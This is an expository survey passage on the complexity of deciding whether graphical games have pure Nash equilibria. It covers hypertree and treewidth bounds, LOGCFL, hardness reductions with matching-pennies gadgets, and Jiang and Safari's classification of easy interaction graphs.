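The cost comes from the merging. If no list has more than N combinations, merging k of them gives at most Nᵏ. A list has roughly ‖G‖^i(G) combinations, where ‖G‖ is the length of the game's description and i(G) its intricacy, so the width multiplies the exponent. Gottlob and colleagues give the size of the acyclic problem as

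‖G‖^O(i(G) × hw(G)),

where hw(G) is the game's hypertree width. With lists of 1,000 combinations, width 2 allows a merged list of a million and width 4 allows one of a trillion.

It follows that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists and finding one take polynomial time for any class of games with bounded hypertree width, if the games are in graphical form or the class has small neighbourhood (Theorem 5.3). The exponent of the running time depends on the width, so the algorithm is not fixed-parameter tractable in the width.

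When a game's payoffs are computed by programs, the theorem needs both of its restrictions. Limiting each player to three neighbours leaves the problem NP-complete, and so does requiring strict acyclicity. Small neighbourhood is a looser condition than the three-neighbour limit, and bounded width is looser than acyclicity, yet together they make the problem tractable. Gottlob and colleagues regard this combination as the main attraction. They believe that many natural games meet both conditions, but they offer no data.

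### Treewidth is enough

Researchers often describe networks by the treewidth of the dependency graph rather than by hypertree width. By Theorem 5.7, a game's hypertree width is at most one more than the treewidth of its dependency graph.

The proof converts a tree decomposition directly. It keeps the tree and makes the scope of each player in a bag a guard of that node. The new bag consists of all the players in those scopes, which are the old bag's members and their neighbours. Each node has as many guards as its old bag had players, which is at most the treewidth plus one. Every scope lies inside a new bag because every player was in some old bag. The third and fourth conditions hold because each new bag consists of exactly the players in its guards.

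The only condition that needs proof is connectedness, which requires the new bags containing any player p to form a connected part of the tree. A new bag contains p if the old bag contained p or a player whose payoff depends on p. The old bags that contained p form a connected part of the tree, and so do those that contained any one such player q. These two parts overlap, because p and q share an edge of the dependency graph and so some old bag contained both. Since the part for each q overlaps the part for p, their union is connected.

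A star with a hundred players around a central one has treewidth 1. Its hypertree width is also 1, even though the central player's constraint covers everyone, because the scope of that constraint can guard a bag containing all the players. In graphical form, the input already includes her payoff table, which is at least as long as the constraint, so the constraint's length is no obstacle. With 20 neighbours instead of a hundred, the table has about two million entries and a computer can solve the game easily. A star becomes difficult only when a short program replaces the table.

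The converse of Theorem 5.7 fails. If every player depends on every other, all the scopes are the same set and the hypertree width is 1, while the dependency graph is a clique whose treewidth is one less than the number of players. Bounding the hypertree width therefore covers strictly more easy games than bounding the treewidth. These games are easy simply because their graphical form contains a full payoff table for every player.

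### Solving in parallel

A polynomial running time doesn't establish whether many processors could share the work. The two-pass method seems hard to divide among processors when the join tree is a long path, because each list can be processed only after the one below it. On a path of 1,000 constraints, the upward pass takes 999 sequential steps.

Processors can solve a path faster by merging adjacent pairs of constraints all at once, recording only which combinations at one end are compatible with which at the other. Each round halves the length of the path, so ten rounds are enough for 1,000 constraints. Trees with branches also allow fast parallel solution. This follows from Theorem 6.1 of Gottlob and colleagues, which states that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is complete for the complexity class LOGCFL if the game is in graphical form and has an acyclic dependency graph, an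 acyclic hypergraph, bounded treewidth or bounded hypertree width.

LOGCFL contains the problems that reduce in logarithmic space to recognising a context-free language, which is a set of strings generated by a simple kind of grammar. One example is the set of correctly nested strings of brackets. Polynomially many processors can solve any problem in LOGCFL in time at most proportional to (log n)² on inputs of length n. For an input of a million symbols, (log₂ n)² is about 400.

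Deciding whether these games have a pure Nash equilibrium is LOGCFL-complete, so a logarithmic-space algorithm for it would give one for every problem in LOGCFL. Such an algorithm does exist for games given by full payoff tables. The problem is LOGCFL-complete even when the dependency graph is a tree. Allowing cycles, up to any fixed hypertree width, makes the lists longer but keeps the problem in LOGCFL.

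The problem is in LOGCFL because the translation takes logarithmic space for graphical games, and CSPs of bounded hypertree width were already known to be in LOGCFL. The hardness proof starts from Boolean circuits. Venkateswaran proved in 1991 that LOGCFL consists of the problems that a certain kind of circuit can solve. The depth of these circuits grows as the logarithm of the input length. Each AND gate has a bounded number of inputs, an OR gate may have any number, and negation applies only to the circuit's inputs.

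When such a circuit outputs "true", a proof tree shows why. It starts at the output gate, includes both inputs of every AND gate it reaches and one true input of every OR gate, and ends at true inputs of the circuit. Gottlob and colleagues first rearrange the circuit so that layers of AND and OR gates alternate. All proof trees then have the same shape, which has only polynomially many nodes because the circuit is shallow.

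The game has one player for each node of the shape. Each player names a gate and a truth value, and her payoff depends on her own action and those of her children in the tree. A player at a leaf does best by naming a true input. A player at an AND node does well by naming a gate and "true" if her two children have named that gate's inputs and "true". At an OR node, it is enough for one child to have named an input of the gate and "true". Two more players play a version of matching pennies that has no stable outcome unless the player at the root names the output gate and "true". The construction is meant to make each pure equilibrium encode a proof tree, so that the game has a pure equilibrium exactly when the circuit outputs "true".

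The published payoffs do not quite achieve this. If the children of an AND player name two gates that are not the inputs of any one AND gate, all her actions have payoff −1, so she can report "true" without support. For example, take a circuit that computes "x and y", with a one-input OR gate above each of x and y, and suppose that x is true and y is false. Both leaves can name x, and both OR players can name the gate above x. The root is then indifferent and can report "true". This is a pure equilibrium, although the circuit outputs "false". A small change repairs the proof: a report of "true" has payoff 1 if it has support and −1 if it does not, and a report of "false" has payoff 0. Then no player reports an unsupported "true" in equilibrium, and the theorem holds.

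### A route through probability

Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2006) derived the known easy cases in a different way and added a new one. They turned a graphical game into a Markov random field, a probability distribution over many variables that is proportional to a product of functions, each of a few variables. Daskalakis's 2005 preprint, *Computing Pure Nash Equilibria via Markov Random Fields*, gives the full construction.

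Each player has a function of her own action and her neighbours' actions, which equals 1 if she plays a best response and ε otherwise, for a fixed 0 ≤ ε < 1. The product of these functions for a joint strategy is ε raised to the number of players who would gain by switching. In FRIENDS, if everyone goes to the opera, only Robert wants to switch, so the product is ε. The product is 1 exactly at the pure equilibria, so we can decide whether the game has a pure equilibrium by finding the most probable joint strategy, which is the one with the largest product, and checking whether its product is 1.

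This approach is closely related to constraint satisfaction. Ortiz, Wang and Gong say it is well known that any CSP with a solution can be recast as a search for the most probable assignment in a Markov random field. Recasting the problem this way makes algorithms from statistics available. For example, with a small positive ε, random sampling favours joint strategies in which few players want to switch, which suggests heuristics for games whose interactions are too far from acyclic for exact methods.

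Daskalakis and Papadimitriou used the junction tree algorithm to get exact answers. It takes a tree decomposition of the primal graph, in which each player's function has all its variables in one bag, and passes messages up and down the tree. Each message sums the products over the actions of players who are not in the next bag. When ε is 0, every joint strategy that is not an equilibrium contributes 0 to these sums. To decide whether an equilibrium exists, the algorithm only needs to record whether each sum is zero or positive, which makes the messages equivalent to semijoins. If it keeps the actual sums, it also counts the equilibria without listing them. In FRIENDS, the sum for mmo in Frank's bag is 2, one for each of George's options.

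The running time therefore depends on the treewidth of the primal graph. The preprint shows that if the dependency graph has treewidth k and no scope has more than D players, the primal graph has treewidth at most (k + 1)D − 1. The proof adds each player's neighbours to the bags that contain her, much as in the proof of Theorem 5.7.

This bound gives a new class of games for which deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists takes polynomial time. In these games, the numbers of actions and neighbours stay below fixed limits, and the treewidth grows at most in proportion to log n, where n is the number of players. The lists are exponential in the size of the bags, but the bags are only logarithmic in n, so the lists are polynomial in n. With two actions, four neighbours and treewidth log₂ n, a bag of the primal graph needs at most 5(log₂ n + 1) players, and its list has at most 32n⁵ combinations.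 A grid 10 players wide and 100 long has roughly this treewidth, since its treewidth is 10 and log₂ 1,000 is just under 10. Theorem 5.3 does not cover a class of such grids whose width keeps growing.

The guarantee is weaker than the example suggests, because the algorithm also has to find a decomposition. The preprint uses an approximate method by Becker and Geiger, which may return a width 3.67 times the smallest possible. In the same example, the bound on the lists then grows from n^5 to about n^18. The result is valuable mainly for showing that treewidth does not have to stay bounded. Daskalakis calls it "quite tight" because the problem is NP-complete for games with three actions and three neighbours when the treewidth is unrestricted. The limit on treewidth therefore cannot be dropped, but this does not rule out a limit somewhat higher than log n.

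If the primal graph itself has treewidth proportional to log n, only the number of actions has to stay bounded, and each player's number of neighbours may grow as log n.

### Covering bags with fractions

Hypertree width counts whole constraints, but Grohe and Marx showed that we can identify more easy CSPs by counting fractions of constraints. A fractional edge cover gives each hyperedge a nonnegative weight so that, for each vertex, the weights of the hyperedges containing it add up to at least 1. The fractional edge cover number is the smallest possible total weight.

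For the ring of Ann, Bob and Cleo, covering all three players takes two whole scopes. If each of the three scopes instead gets a weight of ½, every player receives ½ + ½ = 1 and the total weight is 1.5. Grohe and Marx proved that a CSP of size N whose hypergraph has fractional cover number r has at most Nʳ solutions. A simple algorithm lists them in roughly Nʳ time by adding one variable at a time and keeping only the partial assignments that no constraint rules out.

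Fractional hypertree width applies the same idea to each bag of a tree decomposition separately. Grohe and Marx proved that CSPs of bounded fractional hypertree width can be solved in polynomial time if the input includes a suitable decomposition. Bounded fractional hypertree width is strictly more general than bounded hypertree width. In their example, the vertices are the sets of n numbers chosen from 1 to 2n, and each number has a hyperedge containing the sets that include it. Giving each hyperedge a weight of 1/n covers every vertex with a total weight of 2, but the hypertree width is n.

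A small fractional cover number helps less for graphical games than for CSPs in general. A CSP's lists may be short even when its variables have many possible values, whereas a player's payoff table contains every combination of actions in her scope. If the fractional cover number is r, the product of the table sizes, each raised to the weight of its scope, is at least the number of joint strategies and at most ‖G‖ʳ. Checking every joint strategy therefore takes polynomial time for any fixed r. In the ring with two actions each, every table has four entries, and the product is 4^1.5 = 8, which equals the number of joint strategies. Fractional covers can still help with graphical games too large for this search, when each bag has a small cover but the whole game does not.

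## Proving that a class of games is hard

Proving that a class of games is hard requires a reduction in the opposite direction to the game-to-CSP translation. The reduction takes an instance of a problem already known to be hard, such as solving a CSP or satisfying a logical formula, and builds a game in the class that has a pure Nash equilibrium exactly when the instance has a solution.

A hardness proof must turn a constraint satisfaction problem into a game that has a pure Nash equilibrium exactly when some assignment satisfies every constraint. Making each variable and each constraint a player is not enough. Suppose each variable's player chooses its value and gets the same payoff whatever happens, while each constraint's player earns 1 for correctly reporting whether the chosen values satisfy it. Every assignment then belongs to a pure equilibrium, even if it violates constraints, because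 a constraint's player earns 1 by reporting the violation and has no reason to change. A single player's payoffs cannot rule out a combination of the others' choices, since she always has a best response to it. The game therefore needs extra actions or players, so that whenever a constraint is violated, at least one player can gain by switching actions.

### The 3SAT reduction

Gottlob and colleagues use extra actions. They start from 3SAT, in which a formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, and each clause is true if at least one of its (at most three) variables or negated variables is. The problem stays NP-complete when no variable occurs in more than three clauses, and this is the version they reduce from. Their example is

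(X₁ ∨ X₃ ∨ X₄) ∧ (¬X₂ ∨ X₄) ∧ (X₄ ∨ X₅ ∨ X₆),

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".

The game for this formula has nine players, one for each of the six variables and three clauses. A clause player's neighbours are the players for the variables in her clause, and a variable player's neighbours are the players for the clauses containing her variable, so no player has more than three neighbours. Each player chooses t (true), f (false) or u, which signals a problem.

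| Player | Action | Situation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause | t | all neighbours play t or f, and the clause is true | 3 |
| Clause | u | all neighbours play t or f, and the clause is false | 2 |
| Clause | f | some neighbour plays u | 2 |
| Clause | any | all other cases | 1 |
| Variable | t or f | all neighbours play t or f | 3 |
| Variable | u | some neighbour plays u | 2 |
| Variable | any | all other cases | 1 |

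No pure equilibrium of this game contains the action u. Suppose first that a variable player plays u in an equilibrium. Each of her clause players then has a neighbour playing u, so their only best response is f. But then the variable player gets 1 for playing u and would get 3 for t or f, so u is not a best response. Now suppose that a clause player plays u. Every variable player in her clause then has a neighbour playing u and does best by playing u herself, which the first case rules out.

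Everyone therefore plays t or f in equilibrium. A clause player whose clause is false would want to switch to u, so all the clauses must be true. A clause player whose clause is true does best with t. Conversely, if the variable players choose a satisfying assignment and the clause players all choose t, everyone gets 3, the highest payoff in the game, so nobody can gain by switching.

To see how the alarm works, suppose X₁, X₃ and X₄ are false, which makes the first clause false. Its player switches to u, and the players for its three variables do the same. Because X₄ is in every clause, all three clause players then have a neighbour playing u, so they switch to f. Once no clause player is playing u, the three variable players go back to t or f. If they pick the same values as before, the round repeats. If X₄'s player picks t instead, all the clauses are true and play can settle. If the formula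 is unsatisfiable, no choice of values stops the cycling.

This nine-player game is easy to solve because its dependency graph has eight edges and no cycle, and its payoff tables have only 315 entries. The hardness comes from larger formulas whose clauses share variables in more complicated ways. Two clauses that share two variables are enough to create a cycle.

### What the match implies for counting

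The game's pure equilibria correspond one-to-one with the formula's satisfying assignments. In the example, setting X₄ to true satisfies all three clauses whatever the values of the other five variables, which gives 32 assignments. If X₄ is false, then X₂ must be false, at least one of X₁ and X₃ must be true, and at least one of X₅ and X₆ must be true. This gives 3 × 3 = 9 more assignments, so the game has 41 pure equilibria among its 19,683 joint strategies.

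If a reduction matches equilibria one-to-one with satisfying assignments, any algorithm that counts the equilibria also counts the satisfying assignments. A reduction that preserves only yes and no answers does not guarantee this. Counting satisfying assignments is complete for #P, the class of problems that ask how many short proofs a yes answer has, which researchers generally believe to be much harder than NP. *The Influence of Neighbourhood and Choice* (Fischer, Holzer and Katzenbeisser, 2006) uses its own one-to-one reduction to show that counting pure equilibria is #P-complete even if each player has two actions, two neighbours and only two possible payoffs.

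### A tree-shaped game that is still hard

The 3SAT reduction keeps the number of neighbours small and lets the graph have cycles. Theorem 3.2 of Gottlob and colleagues instead uses a dependency graph that is a tree, but one player has many neighbours and a program computes her payoff.

The reduction turns each variable of any Boolean formula with m variables into a player who chooses t or f and always gets a payoff of 1. It also adds two players, T and H. T plays s ("satisfied") or u ("unsatisfied"), and its payoff depends on all the variable players and on H. H plays g ("good") or b ("bad"), and T is the only other player who affects its payoff.

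H gets a payoff of 1 for playing g when T plays s, or b when T plays u. If the variable players' choices make the formula true, T gets 1 for playing s. If they make it false, T gets 1 for playing u when H plays g, or s when H plays b. All other payoffs of T and H are 0. The table below lists the players who would gain by switching in each case.

| T | H | If the formula is true | If the formula is false |
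|---|---|---|---|
| s | g | nobody | T |
| u | g | T and H | H |
| u | b | T | T |
| s | b | H | H |

When the formula is true, only s with g is stable. When it is false, T and H play a relabeled version of matching pennies, so no combination of actions is stable. The equilibria again correspond one to one with the satisfying assignments.

This game is structurally simple. Each player has two actions, the graph is a star with T at the centre, and the treewidth and hypertree width are both 1. The difficulty comes from representing T's payoff as a short program instead of a table, which would grow exponentially with the number of her neighbours. Running the program on one assignment is quick, but finding an assignment for which it gives the right answer is the satisfiability problem.

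### Conditional matching pennies

T does two jobs in this game, since she checks the formula and also plays pennies against H. Later constructions give the two jobs to different players. Lampis and Lu call the result a conditional matching pennies gadget. It consists of a checker and two added players, P and Q:

- The checker gets 1 for playing 1 when a chosen condition holds and for playing 0 when it fails, and otherwise gets 0.
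- P and Q each watch the checker and one another. If the checker plays 1, their payoffs are constant. If she plays 0, they play matching pennies.

P and Q do not affect the checker's payoff, so she cannot gain by misreporting to stop them from switching actions. The condition must therefore hold in every pure equilibrium.

The rule "x and y must both be 1" is a good test case because it cannot be the Nash constraint of player x. Let X and Y be players with constant payoffs who choose 0 or 1, and let the checker C test whether both have chosen 1. Together with players P and Q, this gives a game with five players and 32 joint strategies.

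| X | Y | C's best response | What P and Q do | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | play matching pennies | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | play matching pennies | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | play matching pennies | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | are indifferent | 4 |

In 16 of the 32 joint strategies, C reports wrongly and wants to switch. In 12 others, she correctly reports 0, and either P or Q wants to switch. Only the remaining four, in which X, Y and C all play 1, are pure Nash equilibria.

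With four equilibria for each solution, counting equilibria would overcount the solutions. If P and Q each get 1 for heads and 0 for tails when C plays 1, only heads-heads is stable, which restores the one-to-one match between equilibria and solutions.

A checker and a pennies pair can enforce any constraint, because the gadget doesn't depend on the particular rule. A CSP with n variables and m constraints becomes a game with n + 3m players. If a constraint covers k variables with a values each, its checker's table has 2aᵏ entries, while P and Q need eight entries each. Lampis and Lu attach such gadgets to constraints in their lower bounds on running time and in a reduction from the clique problem.

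The gadget also works outside graphical games. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria of Action-Graph Games* (2008) combines a circuit with two matching pennies players to prove hardness for action-graph games, which are described by a graph of actions instead of a graph of players. Deciding whether such a game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete even when the action graph has treewidth 1 and constant degree.

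A hardness proof cannot use matching pennies when the class of games does not allow one player to gain by differing from another. In coordination games, for example, players choose colours and gain by matching certain other players. *Coordination Games on Directed Graphs* (2016) nevertheless proves NP-completeness from 3SAT, by giving each clause a small coordination game that has no equilibrium on its own. A hardness proof needs some game from within the class that has no equilibrium, and a way for the other players' choices to give it one.

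### Two actions are enough

Schoenebeck and Vadhan used a checker and two pennies players to extend the result of Gottlob and colleagues from games with three actions per player to games with two. They start from circuit satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some input makes a Boolean circuit output "true". Every input and gate becomes a player who chooses true or false. Input players always get a payoff of 1. A gate player gets 1 if she chooses the value her gate would compute from her neighbours' choices, and 0 otherwise. The player at the output gate, whom they call the judge, controls the two pennies players.

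In a pure equilibrium, all the gate players compute correctly, so the judge plays true only if the input players have chosen a satisfying input. If she plays false, one of the pennies players can always gain by switching, so there is no equilibrium. If she plays true, the pennies players are indifferent between their actions, so each satisfying input gives four equilibria, one for each pair of actions they can play.

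Their theorem is about directed graphs of degree 3, but they count a player as one of the influences on her own payoff, so at most two others influence her. Lampis and Lu state the result for undirected graphs of maximum degree 3. The undirected version needs a small adjustment, because a judge with two inputs has four neighbours, including the two pennies players. Adding a player who copies the output gate, and making her the judge instead, reduces the maximum degree to 3.

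Deciding whether a game has an approximate pure Nash equilibrium is also hard. All payoffs are 0 or 1, so any player who can gain by switching actions gains exactly 1. If the circuit is unsatisfiable, the game therefore has no pure joint strategy in which every player's possible gain is at most 0.99. Thomas and van Leeuwen claimed a polynomial-time algorithm for games with two actions per player, but Lampis and Lu point out that the theorem makes this impossible unless P = NP.

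Fischer and colleagues get down to two actions and two neighbours per player, without any pennies players, by feeding the circuit's output back into it. They first rearrange the circuit so that negation applies only to its inputs. Each input has two "literal" players, one for the input and one for its negation, and both also watch the output player. When the output is true, each literal player does best by playing the value of its literal. When the output is false, each does best by playing true regardless of that value. Every AND and OR gate then becomes true, and so does the output, so no equilibrium can have a false output.

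The circuit for "x and not x" gives a four-player game with no pure Nash equilibrium. If the output player plays true, one of the two literal players plays false because its literal is false, so the output player wants to switch to false. If the output player plays false, both literal players want to play true, and the output player then wants to switch to true. A satisfiable circuit gives a game with exactly one pure equilibrium for each satisfying input.

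These limits cannot go lower unless P = NP. The problem is trivial if each player has only one action. If each player has one neighbour, each connected part of the graph contains at most one cycle, and an algorithm only has to follow best responses around it. Fischer and colleagues show that this takes polynomial time, whatever the number of actions.

### Games given by circuits

Schoenebeck and Vadhan found that, in games whose payoffs are computed by circuits, how hard it is to decide whether a pure Nash equilibrium exists depends on how many actions a player can have. If every player has two actions, a proposed equilibrium is easy to check, and the problem is NP-complete.

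If an action can be a long string of bits, even checking whether a given choice of actions is a pure Nash equilibrium is hard, as in Serna's one-player game. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is then complete for Σ₂P, the class of problems that ask whether there is an x such that, for every y, some quickly checkable condition holds. Researchers believe this class is larger than NP. The problem is this hard even with only two players, and even if one player's gain is always the other's loss.

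The proof uses the players' actions to create the instability. The input is a circuit C(x, y), and the problem is to decide whether some x makes C output 1 for every y. Player 1 chooses a string x or a special action ⊥, and player 2 chooses a string y or ⊥. Player 1's payoff is as follows, and player 2 gets 1 minus that amount.

| | Player 2 plays y | Player 2 plays ⊥ |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays x | C(x, y) | 1 |
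| Player 1 plays ⊥ | 1 | 0 |

If a suitable x exists, player 1 can play it and get 1 whatever player 2 does, so neither can gain by switching. If none exists, a player who has 0 can always get 1 by switching. Player 1 can switch from a string to ⊥ or from ⊥ to a string. If player 1 is playing some x, player 2 can switch to a y for which C(x, y) = 0, which exists because no x is suitable. If player 1 is playing ⊥, player 2 can switch to ⊥. One of the players always has 0, so no joint strategy is stable.

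Restricting players to two actions does not make circuit games easier than ordinary graphical games with more actions. Schoenebeck and Vadhan replace a player who has, for example, eight actions with a binary tree of seven players, each choosing left or right. Following the choices down from the root leads to one of the eight actions. Each of the seven receives the payoff the original player would get from the action reached from her position. In a pure equilibrium they all choose the better branch, so the action reached from the root is a best response.

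### How reductions go wrong

The most common danger is an unintended equilibrium. If the checker in the five-player example got 0 for both reports whenever the rule failed, she could report 1, and P and Q would have no reason to change their actions. The published payoffs in the LOGCFL proof have a fault of this kind.

An extra equilibrium is sometimes acceptable because the theorem concerns a problem other than whether an equilibrium exists. The 3SAT construction in *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) has a "trivial" equilibrium besides those that encode satisfying assignments, so an equilibrium exists whether or not the formula is satisfiable. But the equilibria that encode satisfying assignments give every player a higher payoff than any others do, so the construction is still relevant to how hard it is to find an equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

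A gadget can also violate the theorem's restriction on the games. Suppose we used a single pennies pair for all m constraints to save players. If P's and Q's payoffs depended directly on every checker, each of their tables would have 2ᵐ⁺² entries. Combining the checkers' outputs through a tree of AND players would keep neighbourhoods small, but the tree connects distant parts of the game and can raise its treewidth.

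Giving each constraint its own pair P and Q avoids both problems. Suppose the CSP's primal graph has a tree decomposition of width w. For each constraint, some bag contains all its variables. We attach to that bag a new one containing those variables and the constraint's checker, and attach to the new bag another containing the checker, P and Q. The game's dependency graph therefore has treewidth at most max(w + 1, 2).

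A reduction must also write out the payoff tables in polynomial time. A constraint on 40 two-valued variables may have a short list of allowed combinations, but its checker's table has 2⁴¹ entries, over two trillion. If the class requires undirected graphs and a table over all neighbours, a variable player in 40 constraints needs a table just as long, even though its payoff is constant. Designers avoid this by giving the variable a chain of copies. Each copy gets a payoff of 1 for matching the previous one and takes part in one constraint, so it has at most three neighbours. In their clique reduction, Lampis and Lu encode a choice among n vertices with about log₂ n two-action players, so a checker that compares two such choices has a table of size polynomial in n.

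In all these constructions, the prover chooses the graph as well as the payoffs. That is enough to prove that a broad class, such as all games with three neighbours per player, contains hard games. Jiang and Safari wanted to know which classes of graphs are hard, so the graph was part of the input. They could not add a matching-pennies pair to it and had to create the instability through the payoffs of existing players.

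## Which interaction graphs make the problem easy

Graphical games are easy to decide when their graphs have bounded treewidth, and the reduction from 3SAT shows that some classes of graphs with unbounded treewidth contain hard games. These two results left many classes of graphs unclassified. Jiang and Safari determined which classes of directed graphs with bounded in-degree, where no player has more than some fixed number of neighbours, have a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether a game has a pure Nash equilibrium. The algorithm must work for every game on the graphs in the class, with any payoffs and any number of actions.

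### Equilibria as homomorphisms

A homomorphism from one graph to another is a map that sends every edge of the first to an edge of the second. For example, a homomorphism from a graph to a triangle is a colouring of the graph with three colours, one for each corner. Adjacent vertices get different colours because no corner of the triangle has an edge to itself. A homomorphism from the complete graph on k vertices to another graph identifies a clique of size k in that graph.

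For games, the graphs become coloured hypergraphs, whose edges are ordered lists of vertices, each with a colour. A homomorphism must preserve the order of the vertices and the colours. Lemma 18 of Jiang and Safari turns a game into two coloured hypergraphs:

- The left-hand hypergraph has one vertex per player. It also has one edge per player, in a colour of her own, which lists her first and then her neighbours.
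- The right-hand hypergraph has one vertex per action. For each combination that a player's Nash constraint allows, it has an edge in that player's colour.

A map from left to right assigns an action to each player. It is a homomorphism exactly when it sends every player's edge to an edge of her colour, which means that every player plays a best response.

For FRIENDS, the left-hand hypergraph has five vertices and five edges, and the right-hand one has two vertices, m and o, and 20 edges. A map can send Frank's edge (Frank, Pauline, Robert) to any of the six edges in his colour, such as (m,m,o). Only four of the 32 maps send each of the five edges to an edge of the same colour, and these maps are the four equilibria.

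The homomorphism problem contains the same information as the CSP but splits it between two hypergraphs. The left-hand one records which players influence which others, and the right-hand one records the effect of the payoffs. Restricting a game's graph while allowing any payoffs therefore means restricting only the left-hand hypergraph.

### Grohe's theorem

Grohe, in *The complexity of homomorphism and constraint satisfaction problems*, classified the problems that arise when the left-hand side comes from a given class and the right-hand side can be anything. The theorem has two conditions on the class. It must be recursively enumerable, which means that some program can list all its members, and it must have bounded arity, which means that no edge contains more than some fixed number of vertices. If FPT ≠ W[1], the following statements are then equivalent:

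1. An algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a homomorphism exists.
2. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable, with the size of the left-hand hypergraph as the parameter.
3. The class has bounded treewidth up to homomorphic equivalence.

Two hypergraphs are homomorphically equivalent if each has a homomorphism to the other. They then have homomorphisms to exactly the same right-hand sides, so an algorithm may replace one with the other. A grid, for instance, is equivalent to a single edge, because we can colour its vertices black and white like a chessboard and send each colour to a different end of the edge. A grid therefore has a homomorphism to a graph exactly when that graph has an edge, even though a k-by-k grid has treewidth k.

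The core of a hypergraph is the smallest part of it to which the whole hypergraph has a homomorphism. Bulatov, Dalmau and colleagues (2009) observe in *Enumerating Homomorphisms* that a structure is equivalent to one of treewidth at most w exactly when its core has treewidth at most w. For example, the core of a grid is a single edge, which has treewidth 1. A complete graph is its own core, so taking the core does not reduce its treewidth.

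*The Complexity of Promise Constraint Satisfaction Problem Seen from the Other Side* (Asimi, Barto and Dalmau, 2024) credits the algorithm to Dalmau, Kolaitis and Vardi and the hardness result to Grohe. The hardness proof relies on a theorem of Robertson and Seymour that every graph of sufficiently large treewidth contains a large grid as a minor, which means that deleting vertices and edges and contracting edges can turn the graph into the grid.

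Suppose we want to know whether a graph contains a clique of size k. The proof takes a left-hand structure that contains a grid with k rows and one column for each pair of rows. It builds a right-hand structure so that any homomorphism assigns a vertex and an edge of the graph to each grid position. The vertex must stay the same along each row, and the edge down each column. The vertex must be an end of the edge exactly when the row belongs to the column's pair. For k = 3 and a triangle with corners a, b and c, one solution is as follows.

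| | Rows 1 and 2 | Rows 1 and 3 | Rows 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | a, edge ab | a, edge ac | a, edge bc |
| Row 2 | b, edge ab | b, edge ac | b, edge bc |
| Row 3 | c, edge ab | c, edge ac | c, edge bc |

Each column supplies an edge between the vertices of two rows, so the k vertices form a clique. The argument also requires the left-hand structure to be a core, because otherwise a homomorphism could fold the grid and avoid some of the conditions.

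The reduction depends on the conditions on the class. It has to find a member of the class with a large enough grid, which it can do by listing members until one appears. This may take very long, but parameterised complexity allows it because the time depends only on k. Bounded arity keeps the right-hand structure from becoming too large. Marx (2009), in *Tractable hypergraph properties for constraint satisfaction and conjunctive queries*, calls it surprising that the first two statements of the theorem are equivalent, because fixed-parameter tractability is normally a weaker requirement than polynomial time.

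### Players who influence nobody

For some graphs, we cannot write every homomorphism problem as a game on the same graph, so Grohe's theorem does not immediately classify games.

Every game on an acyclic graph has a pure equilibrium. We can find one by ordering the players so that each comes after the players who influence her, then giving each in turn a best response to the actions already chosen. Later choices don't affect earlier players, so these responses remain best. A k-by-k grid whose arcs all run right or down is acyclic, with in-degree 2 and treewidth k. By Grohe's theorem, the homomorphism problems for such grids, with a separate colour for each edge, are hard, but games on them are easy. This is because a player always has a best response, whereas an arbitrary constraint may leave her no acceptable action.

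Jiang and Safari extend this observation to graphs with cycles. A sink is a player who influences nobody. Their procedure removes all sinks, then any players who have become sinks as a result, and so on until no sinks are left. The remaining graph is the reduced graph. The version of FRIENDS with Laura, who watches George, Pauline and Mary, takes two rounds.

| Players left | Sinks |
|---|---|
| Frank, Pauline, Robert, George, Mary, Laura | Laura |
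| Frank, Pauline, Robert, George, Mary | George, Mary |
| Frank, Pauline, Robert | none |

George and Mary are not sinks at first, because Laura's payoff depends on what they do. Removing Laura makes them sinks, and removing them leaves Frank, Pauline and Robert. The removal stops there because Frank and Pauline influence each other, as do Frank and Robert. The dependency graph of all six players has treewidth 3, but that of the remaining three is a path, which has treewidth 1.

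Removing a sink v never changes whether a game has a pure equilibrium. If the whole game has an equilibrium, everyone except v plays a best response in it, and their payoffs do not depend on v, so their actions are an equilibrium of the game without v. Conversely, given an equilibrium of the game without v, we can add v with a best response to its neighbours' actions. This gives nobody else a reason to switch, so the result is an equilibrium of the whole game. Repeating the argument for each removed player shows that a game has a pure equilibrium exactly when its reduced game does.

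The number of equilibria can change. The reduced version of FRIENDS has two, and George's indifference doubles them.

The players who remain are those from whom some chain of influence leads to a cycle, even if they are not on a cycle themselves. A player whom nobody influences still matters if she influences two others who respond to each other, because her action may determine whether those two have actions that are best responses to each other.

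### The classification

Corollary 17 of Jiang and Safari characterizes the easy cases for graphical games, assuming FPT ≠ W[1]. For any recursively enumerable class of directed graphs with bounded in-degree, deciding whether a game on these graphs has a pure equilibrium takes polynomial time if and only if the reduced graphs, ignoring arc directions, have bounded treewidth. As in Grohe's theorem, these are also exactly the cases where the problem is fixed-parameter tractable, here with the size of the game's graph as the parameter.

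An algorithm for the easy classes removes the sinks, translates the remaining game into a CSP and solves the CSP with a tree decomposition. Because the in-degree is bounded, the treewidth of the CSP's primal graph is within a constant factor of the treewidth of the reduced graph.

Homomorphic equivalence does not appear in the corollary because each player in a graphical game has her own payoff table, so every edge in the left-hand hypergraph has a different colour. A homomorphism from this hypergraph to itself must therefore map each edge to itself and leave every vertex fixed. This makes the hypergraph its own core, so no smaller hypergraph is homomorphically equivalent to it.

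If all influence is mutual, only a player with no neighbours can be a sink. The easy classes are then those whose graphs have bounded treewidth.

The corollary also settles a case that earlier work left open, where treewidth grows like log n for n players and the number of actions is unlimited. Such a class is hard if its reduced graphs also have unbounded treewidth. This does not contradict Daskalakis and Papadimitriou's polynomial-time result for treewidth of that order, because they limit the number of actions. In Jiang and Safari's hardness proof, the actions include all the vertices of the right-hand hypergraph, so their number grows with the input.

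This freedom limits what the classification implies about a particular network. A hard class contains some difficult games, perhaps with very many actions and contrived payoffs. Other games on the same graphs can be easy, for instance if every player has an action that is best whatever the others do.

### Building an unstable game on a given graph

To prove that every class of graphs outside the easy ones is hard, Jiang and Safari have to build unstable games on the graphs in that class, and they can choose only the actions and payoffs.

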